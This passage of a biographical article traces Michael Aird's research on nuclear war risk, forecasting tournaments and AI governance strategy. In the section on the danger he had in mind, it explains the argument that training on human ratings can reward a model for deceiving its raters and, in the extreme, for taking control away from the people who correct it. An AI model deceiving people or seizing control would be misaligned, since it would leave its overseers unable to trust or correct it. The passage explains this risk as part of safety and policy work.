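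These aims can conflict, as he noted in *Goals we might have when taking actions* (2021). A student might have to choose between writing a thesis on an urgent topic and training under an excellent supervisor who works on something less relevant. The supervisor is the better choice if the student's later work matters more than the thesis. Aird used similar reasoning in choosing his own employer, joining Rethink Priorities partly because he thought he could help it grow.

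### Nine mistakes about nuclear war

After about a year of part-time research on nuclear risk, Aird drafted an essay, *9 mistakes to avoid when thinking about nuclear risk* (2021), which he never finished. He had made several of the mistakes himself. His main advice was to ask which nuclear wars are possible, how likely each one is and how bad each would be, rather than treat nuclear war as one kind of event.

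The expected deaths from a nuclear conflict range from thousands to billions, depending largely on how many weapons are used. A conflict could consist of a single explosion with no retaliation, or of tens of thousands of explosions if arsenals grow. People who assume that any nuclear war would be the largest possible one will overestimate the danger. They may also give a conflict between the United States and North Korea the same priority as one between the United States and Russia, or overlook ways of keeping a war small once it has begun.

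The harm from a nuclear war also depends on the targets. Strategists call attacks on cities and civilians countervalue strikes, and attacks on missile silos, command centres and other military targets counterforce strikes. The two can overlap, because a capital city may contain command centres and some silos are close to towns. Cities contain far more people and flammable material, so the same number of weapons will usually kill many more people at once if they fall on cities, and send more soot high into the atmosphere, where it could block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter. Aird thought that anywhere from none to all of the explosions in a war might be on cities.

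Aird considered nuclear winter likely if thousands of weapons exploded over densely populated areas and unlikely with fewer than a hundred, but he wanted a clearer idea of the probabilities in between. He thought a nuclear winter would probably kill at least hundreds of millions of people, mostly through famine, and that even then an existential catastrophe was plausible but unlikely. He warned against ignoring these effects and against assuming the worst, since the effects depend on disputed questions about fires, soot, crops and how people would adapt.

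Aird also thought it was a mistake to assume that nuclear weapons have no benefits, because they probably make their owners safer and may deter some wars. Abolishing them would not be permanent, since states could build them again. He thought it unlikely that more than two additional states would acquire them in the coming decades, or that any state would double its arsenal, but gave each possibility more than a 1% chance and perhaps more than 10%. Larger arsenals could change the risk a great deal. In a passage Aird quoted elsewhere, the researcher Carl Shulman calculated that if the United States and China spent the same share of their economies on the military as in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear weapons, they could build millions of warheads in about a decade.

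The draft still has gaps where Aird meant to give examples of useful measures, and the ninth mistake, ignoring future technology, is only a heading. In 2022 he put some of his unfinished projects into an appendix, *Additional nuclear risk research ideas*, with links to his notes so that others could continue the work. There he also questioned the assumption that only huge wars matter much to the long-term future. A smaller exchange between India and Pakistan might lead to other wars, encourage states to develop new weapons, or make it harder for governments to cooperate on AI. He didn't know whether this was plausible, but even a very large war seemed unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe directly, so a fairly small chance of such indirect effects could still be important.

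### The forecasting tournament

Aird wanted probabilities for many of these possibilities, so he organised a tournament with Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. It opened on 22 June 2021 with $2,500 in prizes. The planned questions covered armed conflict, the start of a nuclear war, escalation and targeting, arsenals, policies on the use of weapons, new technology, climate and famine, and ways to reduce the risk.

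Metaculus later split the project in two. Questions whose answers would be known by the end of January 2024 stayed in the *Nuclear Risk Tournament*, and longer-range ones, mostly for 2030, 2035 or 2050, went to the *Nuclear Risk Horizons Project*. The project also had an essay prize of $1,000, because a forecast alone does not explain what makes an event likely or what anyone could do about it. By 12 November 2021, 151 people had made 3,503 forecasts on 113 questions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus made the tournament private while it reviewed its security.

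The tournament ended in 2024, and RyanBeck's *Winners of the Nuclear Risk Tournament* lists the three winners by username. Aird had always planned to summarise the main results for decision-makers, but wrote in 2022 that he had "very annoyingly" not had time. The missing summary mattered because he expected many of them to lack the time or background to work through the questions themselves. The scores measure only how well people forecast over two or three years, so they are weak evidence about whose forecasts for 2050 to trust, and even weaker evidence about estimates of extinction.

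### A second database

Aird also began a database of nuclear risk estimates, meant to improve on his 2020 collection. He explained the design in a short talk, *Aggregating & inferring from x-risk estimates*. Readers of the 2020 database had to compare figures for different periods and outcomes themselves. In the new one, Aird planned to convert estimates into a few common quantities, such as the yearly probability of any nuclear conflict, and show his assumptions. He was considering giving better sources more weight. He also wanted to show several kinds of average and how widely the estimates varied, because people often used only the arithmetic mean.

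Three published estimates show why the choice of average matters. Besides Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war and the 2008 survey's 1%, there is the 0.005% in a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. The organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Nuclear weapons*, gives the same range, from 0.005% to 1%, for the next 100 years. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 0.005%) / 3 ≈ 0.37%

and the geometric mean, the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, is

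(0.1% × 1% × 0.005%)<sup>1/3</sup> ≈ 0.08%

The arithmetic mean is more than four times as high, because it depends mostly on the survey's 1%. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it is more sensitive to very low estimates. If the lowest figure were a hundred times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be about 0.37%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.02%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of a later forecasting tournament, leaves out zeros for all its averages. Counting the survey half as much as the others would lower the arithmetic mean to 0.24% and the geometric mean to 0.05%.

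The three estimates are for different outcomes, which averaging can't fix. As with the AI estimates, the survey's figure covers only extinction, while Ord's covers any existential catastrophe. Pamlin and Armstrong's is for an "infinite impact" by 2115, which means extinction or a collapse without recovery. Their different time periods matter much less, since extending the survey's 1% from 92 years to a century raises it only to about 1.09%.

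Aird listed many objections to the database himself. The estimates might be too noisy or biased for any average to be useful, and readers might give them too much weight compared with other evidence. His earlier worries about anchoring, copied estimates and reputation applied here too, and readers might also take the figures to imply that nuclear war is unlikely. The database might not be worth the time, because people's disagreements about what to do often don't depend on the level of risk. He noted that one could also collect estimates of how a war might start or how well a measure would work. Adding these is a good answer to the last objection, but it makes the database larger and harder to maintain.

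### Comparison with the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions). They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, tried to persuade one another, and could then revise their forecasts. The median final estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.55% among the 13 nuclear experts and 0.074% among the superforecasters.

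For comparison, the institute lists 1.58% from "Aird 2021", almost three times the experts' estimate and 21 times the superforecasters'. It describes this as an extrapolated median estimate of nuclear risk's contribution to total existential risk by 2100. That could mean a share of the total risk, but the institute ranks the figure alongside ordinary probabilities. Aird's nuclear database was supposed to produce this kind of number.

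Aird's figure covers existential catastrophe in general, while the tournament counted only extinction or a fall in the world population to below 5,000. A war that killed 99% of humanity and permanently ended civilisation would leave about 80 million people, so it would be an existential catastrophe but would not count as extinction in the tournament. Aird's figure should therefore be higher, other things being equal. Definitions don't fully explain the differences between the estimates, though, because Ord's 0.1% also covers existential catastrophe in general and is lower than the nuclear experts' estimate for extinction alone.

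The tournament's results also support Aird's advice to separate small wars from large ones. The two groups gave similar estimates for a single deadly use of a nuclear weapon, but differed more as the outcomes became more severe.

| Outcome by the end of 2030 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| One use of a nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people | 4% | 4.5% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.5% | 1% |
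| Extinction, or a population below 5,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% |

Only four nuclear experts answered the question in the top row, so the close agreement there may be partly luck. The institute suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global war would.

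The forecasters could learn little from history. Some used the rule of three, under which an event that has not happened in *n* trials probably has a rate below 3/*n*. After 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, this gives an upper limit of about 3.9% on the yearly chance, and almost every estimate anyone had given was below that. Others adjusted their forecasts for near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, but had to guess how close each one had come to war. The forecasters were also unsure to what extent military commanders would target cities.

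## AI governance work, from 2022 to 2026

Aird led the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities with Amanda El-Dakhakhni. The team studied which changes in policy, or in how companies build AI, would make an existential catastrophe less likely. It had to work out what could happen and what to do about it at the same time, whereas on nuclear risk Aird had advised doing the first before the second. By mid-2023 the team had about eight people, which Aird told Hear This Idea was roughly a tenth of the field by headcount. He had been teaching school mathematics three years and three months earlier, and for that reason he did not think the team's share of the field was a good sign.

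Ben Cottier studied how quickly an advance in large language models spreads from one developer to others, and what slows it down. Other researchers on the team looked at American export controls on chips and at what AI companies could soon be persuaded to do about risk. Abi Olvera worked with Rethink Priorities on a database of policy ideas, mostly for the United States, that might be feasible within five to ten years. Aird found it odd that nobody had already listed the options in one place.

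### The danger he had in mind

Aird sketched the case for worrying about AI for his interviewers and told listeners that he was not properly justifying it. He was concerned with transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He thought it was possible because human brains already have abilities on that scale, and he saw no reason why only living tissue could have them. Several well-funded companies were trying to build it, and he expected one of them to succeed unless another disaster came first. His best guess was a 50% chance by 2040, but he would not have been shocked if it took five years or 120. Surveys of mainstream machine learning researchers pointed to about 2060.

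Much of his case depends on the further claim that the easiest way to build such a system is unsafe, an argument he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Developers train a large model and have people rate its answers, and the training reinforces whatever gets high ratings. But people sometimes rate a wrong answer highly. A model that can predict when they will do so gets higher ratings by telling them what they expect to hear than by telling the truth, so the training rewards deception even though nobody intended it and even if the model has no malice or consciousness. In the extreme case, the people who can correct the system prevent it from getting the highest possible reward, and it can stop them by taking control.

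One interviewer asked why a company would run this risk if its chief executive would die along with everyone else. Aird answered that people often accept a small risk of death in return for some benefit. Suppose a company can make much more money by moving faster, but doing so adds one percentage point to existential risk. The company keeps the profit, while nearly all the possible loss falls on other people and future generations. If it holds back, a rival may go ahead anyway.

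Aird also worried that people might misuse AI that does what they want, and that AI assistants might become so widespread that nobody would understand or control the world's institutions any more. He thought accidents deserved most of the attention for the time being, because people can deliberately misuse a powerful system only if it does what they want.

Aird put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about 25%, but said he had mostly deferred to other people and gave the number little weight. It is two and a half times Ord's estimate, although Ord's covers only unaligned AI. Aird also warned that the 25% doesn't measure how much people can reduce the risk. Alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) might already be certain to fail or certain to succeed. If catastrophe were certain in a quarter of possible worlds and impossible in the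 rest, the risk would be 25%, but nobody's work could change it. He doubted that the situation was so extreme. By the best estimates he had seen, only about 400 people were working on the problem out of concern for existential risk, some 100 of them on governance, and he thought it would be strange if they could do nothing useful.

Aird planned his own work roughly as if there were a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2030, though his actual estimate was ten years later. He reasoned that if it came early, fewer people would have prepared for it, so each person's work would matter more.

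### From a theory of victory to a concrete action

Aird organised the options in three layers. The top layer consists of theories of victory, which are accounts of how the world could get through the arrival of advanced AI without an existential catastrophe. The middle layer consists of intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but less specific than a particular project. The bottom layer consists of actions.

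Aird described five theories of victory. In the first, treaties and international bodies set limits on dangerous AI development, check that countries observe them and punish those that don't, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency and arms control agreements have done for nuclear weapons. In the second, the United States and its allies do this with their own power, for example through export controls. In the third, the leading AI companies agree on good practices, which standards bodies and then governments make formal, though Aird noted that antitrust law might forbid such an agreement. In the fourth, a single company builds an AI that is aligned and only just capable enough to end the immediate danger, perhaps by doing alignment research or helping to set up a treaty. In the fifth, humanity muddles through with many imperfect safeguards that cover one another's gaps.

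Aird admitted that muddling through was vaguer than the other theories of victory. Convergence Analysis, his former employer, later argued that a theory of victory should be plausible and guide action. Muddling through hardly meets the second condition because almost any sensible measure would fit it.

One can also begin with a threat model, an account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and look for steps in it that could be prevented. For example, several companies might race for profit without understanding that their models could deceive them. An international agreement to limit dangerous training could stop the race, but only if governments can tell who is breaking it. One intermediate goal is therefore to know where the specialised chips for training AI are, and perhaps to restrict what their owners do with them. The next step is to decide which chip companies and government agencies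 to approach and what to ask of them. Chipmakers could check who their customers are, as banks do, or add features that let an inspector outside a data centre tell what the chips inside are doing.

One goal can serve several theories, so the layers do not form a simple tree. Chip monitoring, for example, would help both an American-led coalition and an international regime. The export controls that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 keep more AI development in the United States and allied countries, which suits the American-led theory, but they also raise tension with China and so may make a treaty harder to reach. Aird added that they might instead give the United States more leverage to bring China into a treaty.

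Aird imagined someone who gives 20% of their attention to the American-led theory and 15% to the international one. If chip monitoring helps each theory by one unit, its score is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. If export controls help the first by one unit and set back the second by one, their score is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05, and a small change in the weights would make it negative. Aird said that one could in theory fill in such numbers for every goal, but that nobody was really going to, and that the results would not be very robust. The method is useful mainly for finding goals, like chip monitoring, that look good under a wide range of weights.

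The weights measure where effort should go, so they can differ from the chances of success. A theory that will probably succeed without help deserves less attention. The weights also depend on timing. Aird thought a treaty was less likely to work than action by companies, but a treaty takes years to set up, while companies can change course quickly. So he wanted some people to start on treaties at once, even though they might conclude in four years that the effort had been wasted.

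In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that Aird co-founded, later did a fuller version of this exercise. They compared nine "strategic visions", which are close to Aird's theories of victory, and examined which policies suit each one. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of them. Increasing America's lead over China looks less valuable under visions based on preserving a balance of power. Aird saw much the same difficulty with the export controls. The agreement is weak confirmation because the researchers worked at a think tank he co-founded.

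Convergence Analysis preferred to start from the good outcome, partly because a measure against one threat can undermine work against another. Aird wanted researchers to spend some time on both this approach and starting from individual threats. He thought that "by default we're absolutely screwed", but that "probably we're going to be okay" because he expected many people to act in time. If he was right, how to reach safety is complicated enough to be worth studying.

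### Ways of making things worse

Aird spent much of the interview on how well-meant work in this field can do harm. A company or government may adopt a poor policy early and find it hard to replace. Campaigners may make AI risk look like the concern of one political party, and he guessed that it was more likely to become associated with the left because of who was talking about it. Someone who hears a true warning about how powerful advanced AI could be may decide to build it first, believing that they will do it safely. Two or three leading developers might agree on limits, but he thought twenty would find it very hard.

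He also cited the unilateralist's curse. If ten well-meaning people independently judge whether something dangerous is safe to publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Aird recommended talking to other people first, including some inclined to worry, and taking the most care over actions that are hard to reverse.

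When an interviewer suggested that people should therefore stay away from the field, Aird strongly disagreed. He thought that someone who considers a problem hugely important but doesn't know how to help has a reason to research it, and that it would be odd to conclude they should work on something much less important. He also accepted that research could go on too long, because if every cautious person holds back, less cautious people will make the policy.

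### What the specialists said

Aird and his colleague Max Räuker ran a survey to find out which AI governance goals were good enough to act on. Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, commissioned it. Aird and Räuker announced the survey on the EA Forum on 17 March 2023 in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, posted under the usernames MichaelA and MaxRa.

In October and November 2022, they wrote to 229 people they had reason to think were knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view. Some worked full time on existential risk from AI, and others knew a lot about it. Of the 229 people, 107 (47%) replied. Aird believed each respondent had spent several hours on the questions.

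In their survey, Räuker and Aird asked each respondent for their theory of victory, their estimate of the existential risk from AI, and when they expected transformative AI. In the interview, Aird mentioned a survey of people working on AI risk, presumably this one, whose respondents gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by roughly 2042.

The main part of the survey listed 53 intermediate goals. For each goal, respondents used a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 to rate how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on it for at least five years. They also said how likely it was that more research or debate would change their minds.

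Aird named five of the goals near the top:

- making very large clusters of AI chips more secure, and monitoring them, worldwide;
- convincing more people at the top AI companies in democracies that advanced AI poses massive threats;
- increasing American or British government spending on security features in AI chips;
- improving coordination among the leading AI companies;
- reducing the chance of conflict between great powers.

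Great-power conflict is on the list because a country at war may take risks it would refuse in peacetime. Aird's example was the Manhattan Project, which went ahead with the first nuclear test even though some scientists had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. But he doubted that his own field could add much, since many other people already work to prevent such wars.

The next goals, rated slightly lower, were more public money for AI safety research, greater caution about publishing results, and more liability for AI companies when their products cause harm. Respondents disliked more government spending on AI research in general. Räuker and Aird had expected this. They included some goals they thought were bad so that they could show the people pursuing them what specialists thought.

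Aird, who was not certain of the statistic, put the standard deviation of the scores at about 1.3 points. Random answers would have given 2, so the respondents agreed somewhat, but not closely. When rating how easily they might change their minds, they averaged near the middle of the scale. Aird thought that people who disagreed about a goal should debate it to find out why, and that goals everyone was unsure about needed more research.

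Respondents also suggested their own goals. Several wanted outside organisations to audit AI companies and their models. Others wanted to slow progress in AI capabilities or help policymakers decide well. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found overwhelming support for independent model audits among 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Its sample was smaller but less confined to people already worried about existential risk, so its finding is useful support for the suggestion of outside audits.

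The wording of the main question limits what the ratings mean. Respondents judged spending by a funder that most of them probably trusted to act carefully, and many might have objected to a careless attempt at the same goal. They were also rating the use of money, and a goal that could use another $25 million may have little use for another researcher. Räuker and Aird deliberately left out most work on forecasting and on building up the field, which Aird thought was so obviously important that it didn't need a survey. Nearly everyone they asked already took the risk seriously. The results show what that community favoured, which is weaker evidence about what would work than a careful argument that starts with a catastrophe and works back to the measures that would prevent it.

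The survey also became outdated quickly. Most of the replies came after the October export controls, which may have drawn attention to chips, although Aird said specialists at a September meeting had been just as keen on them. All came before ChatGPT's release. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' announcement, Aird regretted the timing, because later events had created policy opportunities that the list did not reflect. He expected that respondents in mid-2023 would have been more willing to raise the alarm within governments and companies. He still thought the report was a good second step for newcomers, and knew of two training programmes that had assigned it. An April 2023 reading list, *AI policy ideas*, also included it among the first things to read.

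At first, people had to request access to the folder of results. One reader asked why the post did not summarise the results, and was referred to the sharing policy in the report. Aird approved every request, and by July 2023 he had opened the folder to anyone with the link. He had changed his mind somewhat about the risks and benefits, and the folder had apparently reached its limit on individual users.

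### The goals in 2026

Audits and chips have become ordinary subjects of AI policy. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a job notice from June 2026, lists "evaluations and auditing" and "compute and export controls" among the biggest questions in American AI policy. In 2023, Aird was pleased that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had been able to test GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities, but he also wanted auditors to examine whether a model would deceive people and how the company behind it managed risk.

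The technology for monitoring chips is less mature. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that can help verify or restrict its use. Longview Philanthropy described them as an emerging field that it had helped start in 2025, three years after the survey's respondents put security features in chips near the top of their list.

Foreign-policy experts are pessimistic about international control of AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports on a survey of 350 of them about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought that domestic institutions such as regulators and courts would keep pace with the technology. This fits Aird's doubts about a treaty. But when asked what might lead to a binding multilateral agreement, the experts most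 often chose a deal between the United States and China. If they are right, measures that worsen relations between the two countries do more harm than their effect on chip supplies suggests.

### IAPS, RAND and Longview

Aird was co-director of IAPS until November 2023, according to his IAPS profile, and stayed on as an adviser. He became a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, the American research organisation, where he joined the predecessor of the Center on AI, Security, and Technology in its early months. According to his profile at Longview Philanthropy, he rose to associate director and helped the centre grow to more than 100 people. He is now Longview's AI Program Director and leads its AI grantmaking. He also sits on the board of the MATS Program and is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

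Longview advises large donors and makes grants on AI and nuclear weapons. In 2025 it directed more than $50 million to more than 50 projects across both subjects. Its AI team supported policy advocacy in the United States, which it considered underfunded, and the work on chips. It also supported research on digital sentience, or whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Longview had six AI grantmakers at the start of 2026, and by June it was looking for up to three more to work on American policy. In the job notice, it asked for people who can estimate a grant's cost-effectiveness and explain their reasoning openly.

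Members of the public can give to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants that year. The recipients included groups that train people for government work on AI, arrange discussions between the United States and China about AI and arms control, or test what AI systems can do. Donors who give more than $100,000 can use private funds for frontier AI, digital sentience and nuclear weapons policy. Longview reports on these funds only to their donors, so that it can support riskier or confidential projects.

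One commenter on the EA Forum endorsed the private fund for frontier AI but not the one for digital sentience. The commenter thought what mattered was which minds will fill the universe in the distant future, and feared that the digital sentience fund would mostly recruit people to study whether today's AI systems are conscious. The fund's manager, a colleague of Aird's, replied that the long-term future was the fund's main concern too, but that broad research and recruitment were among the best ways to influence it.
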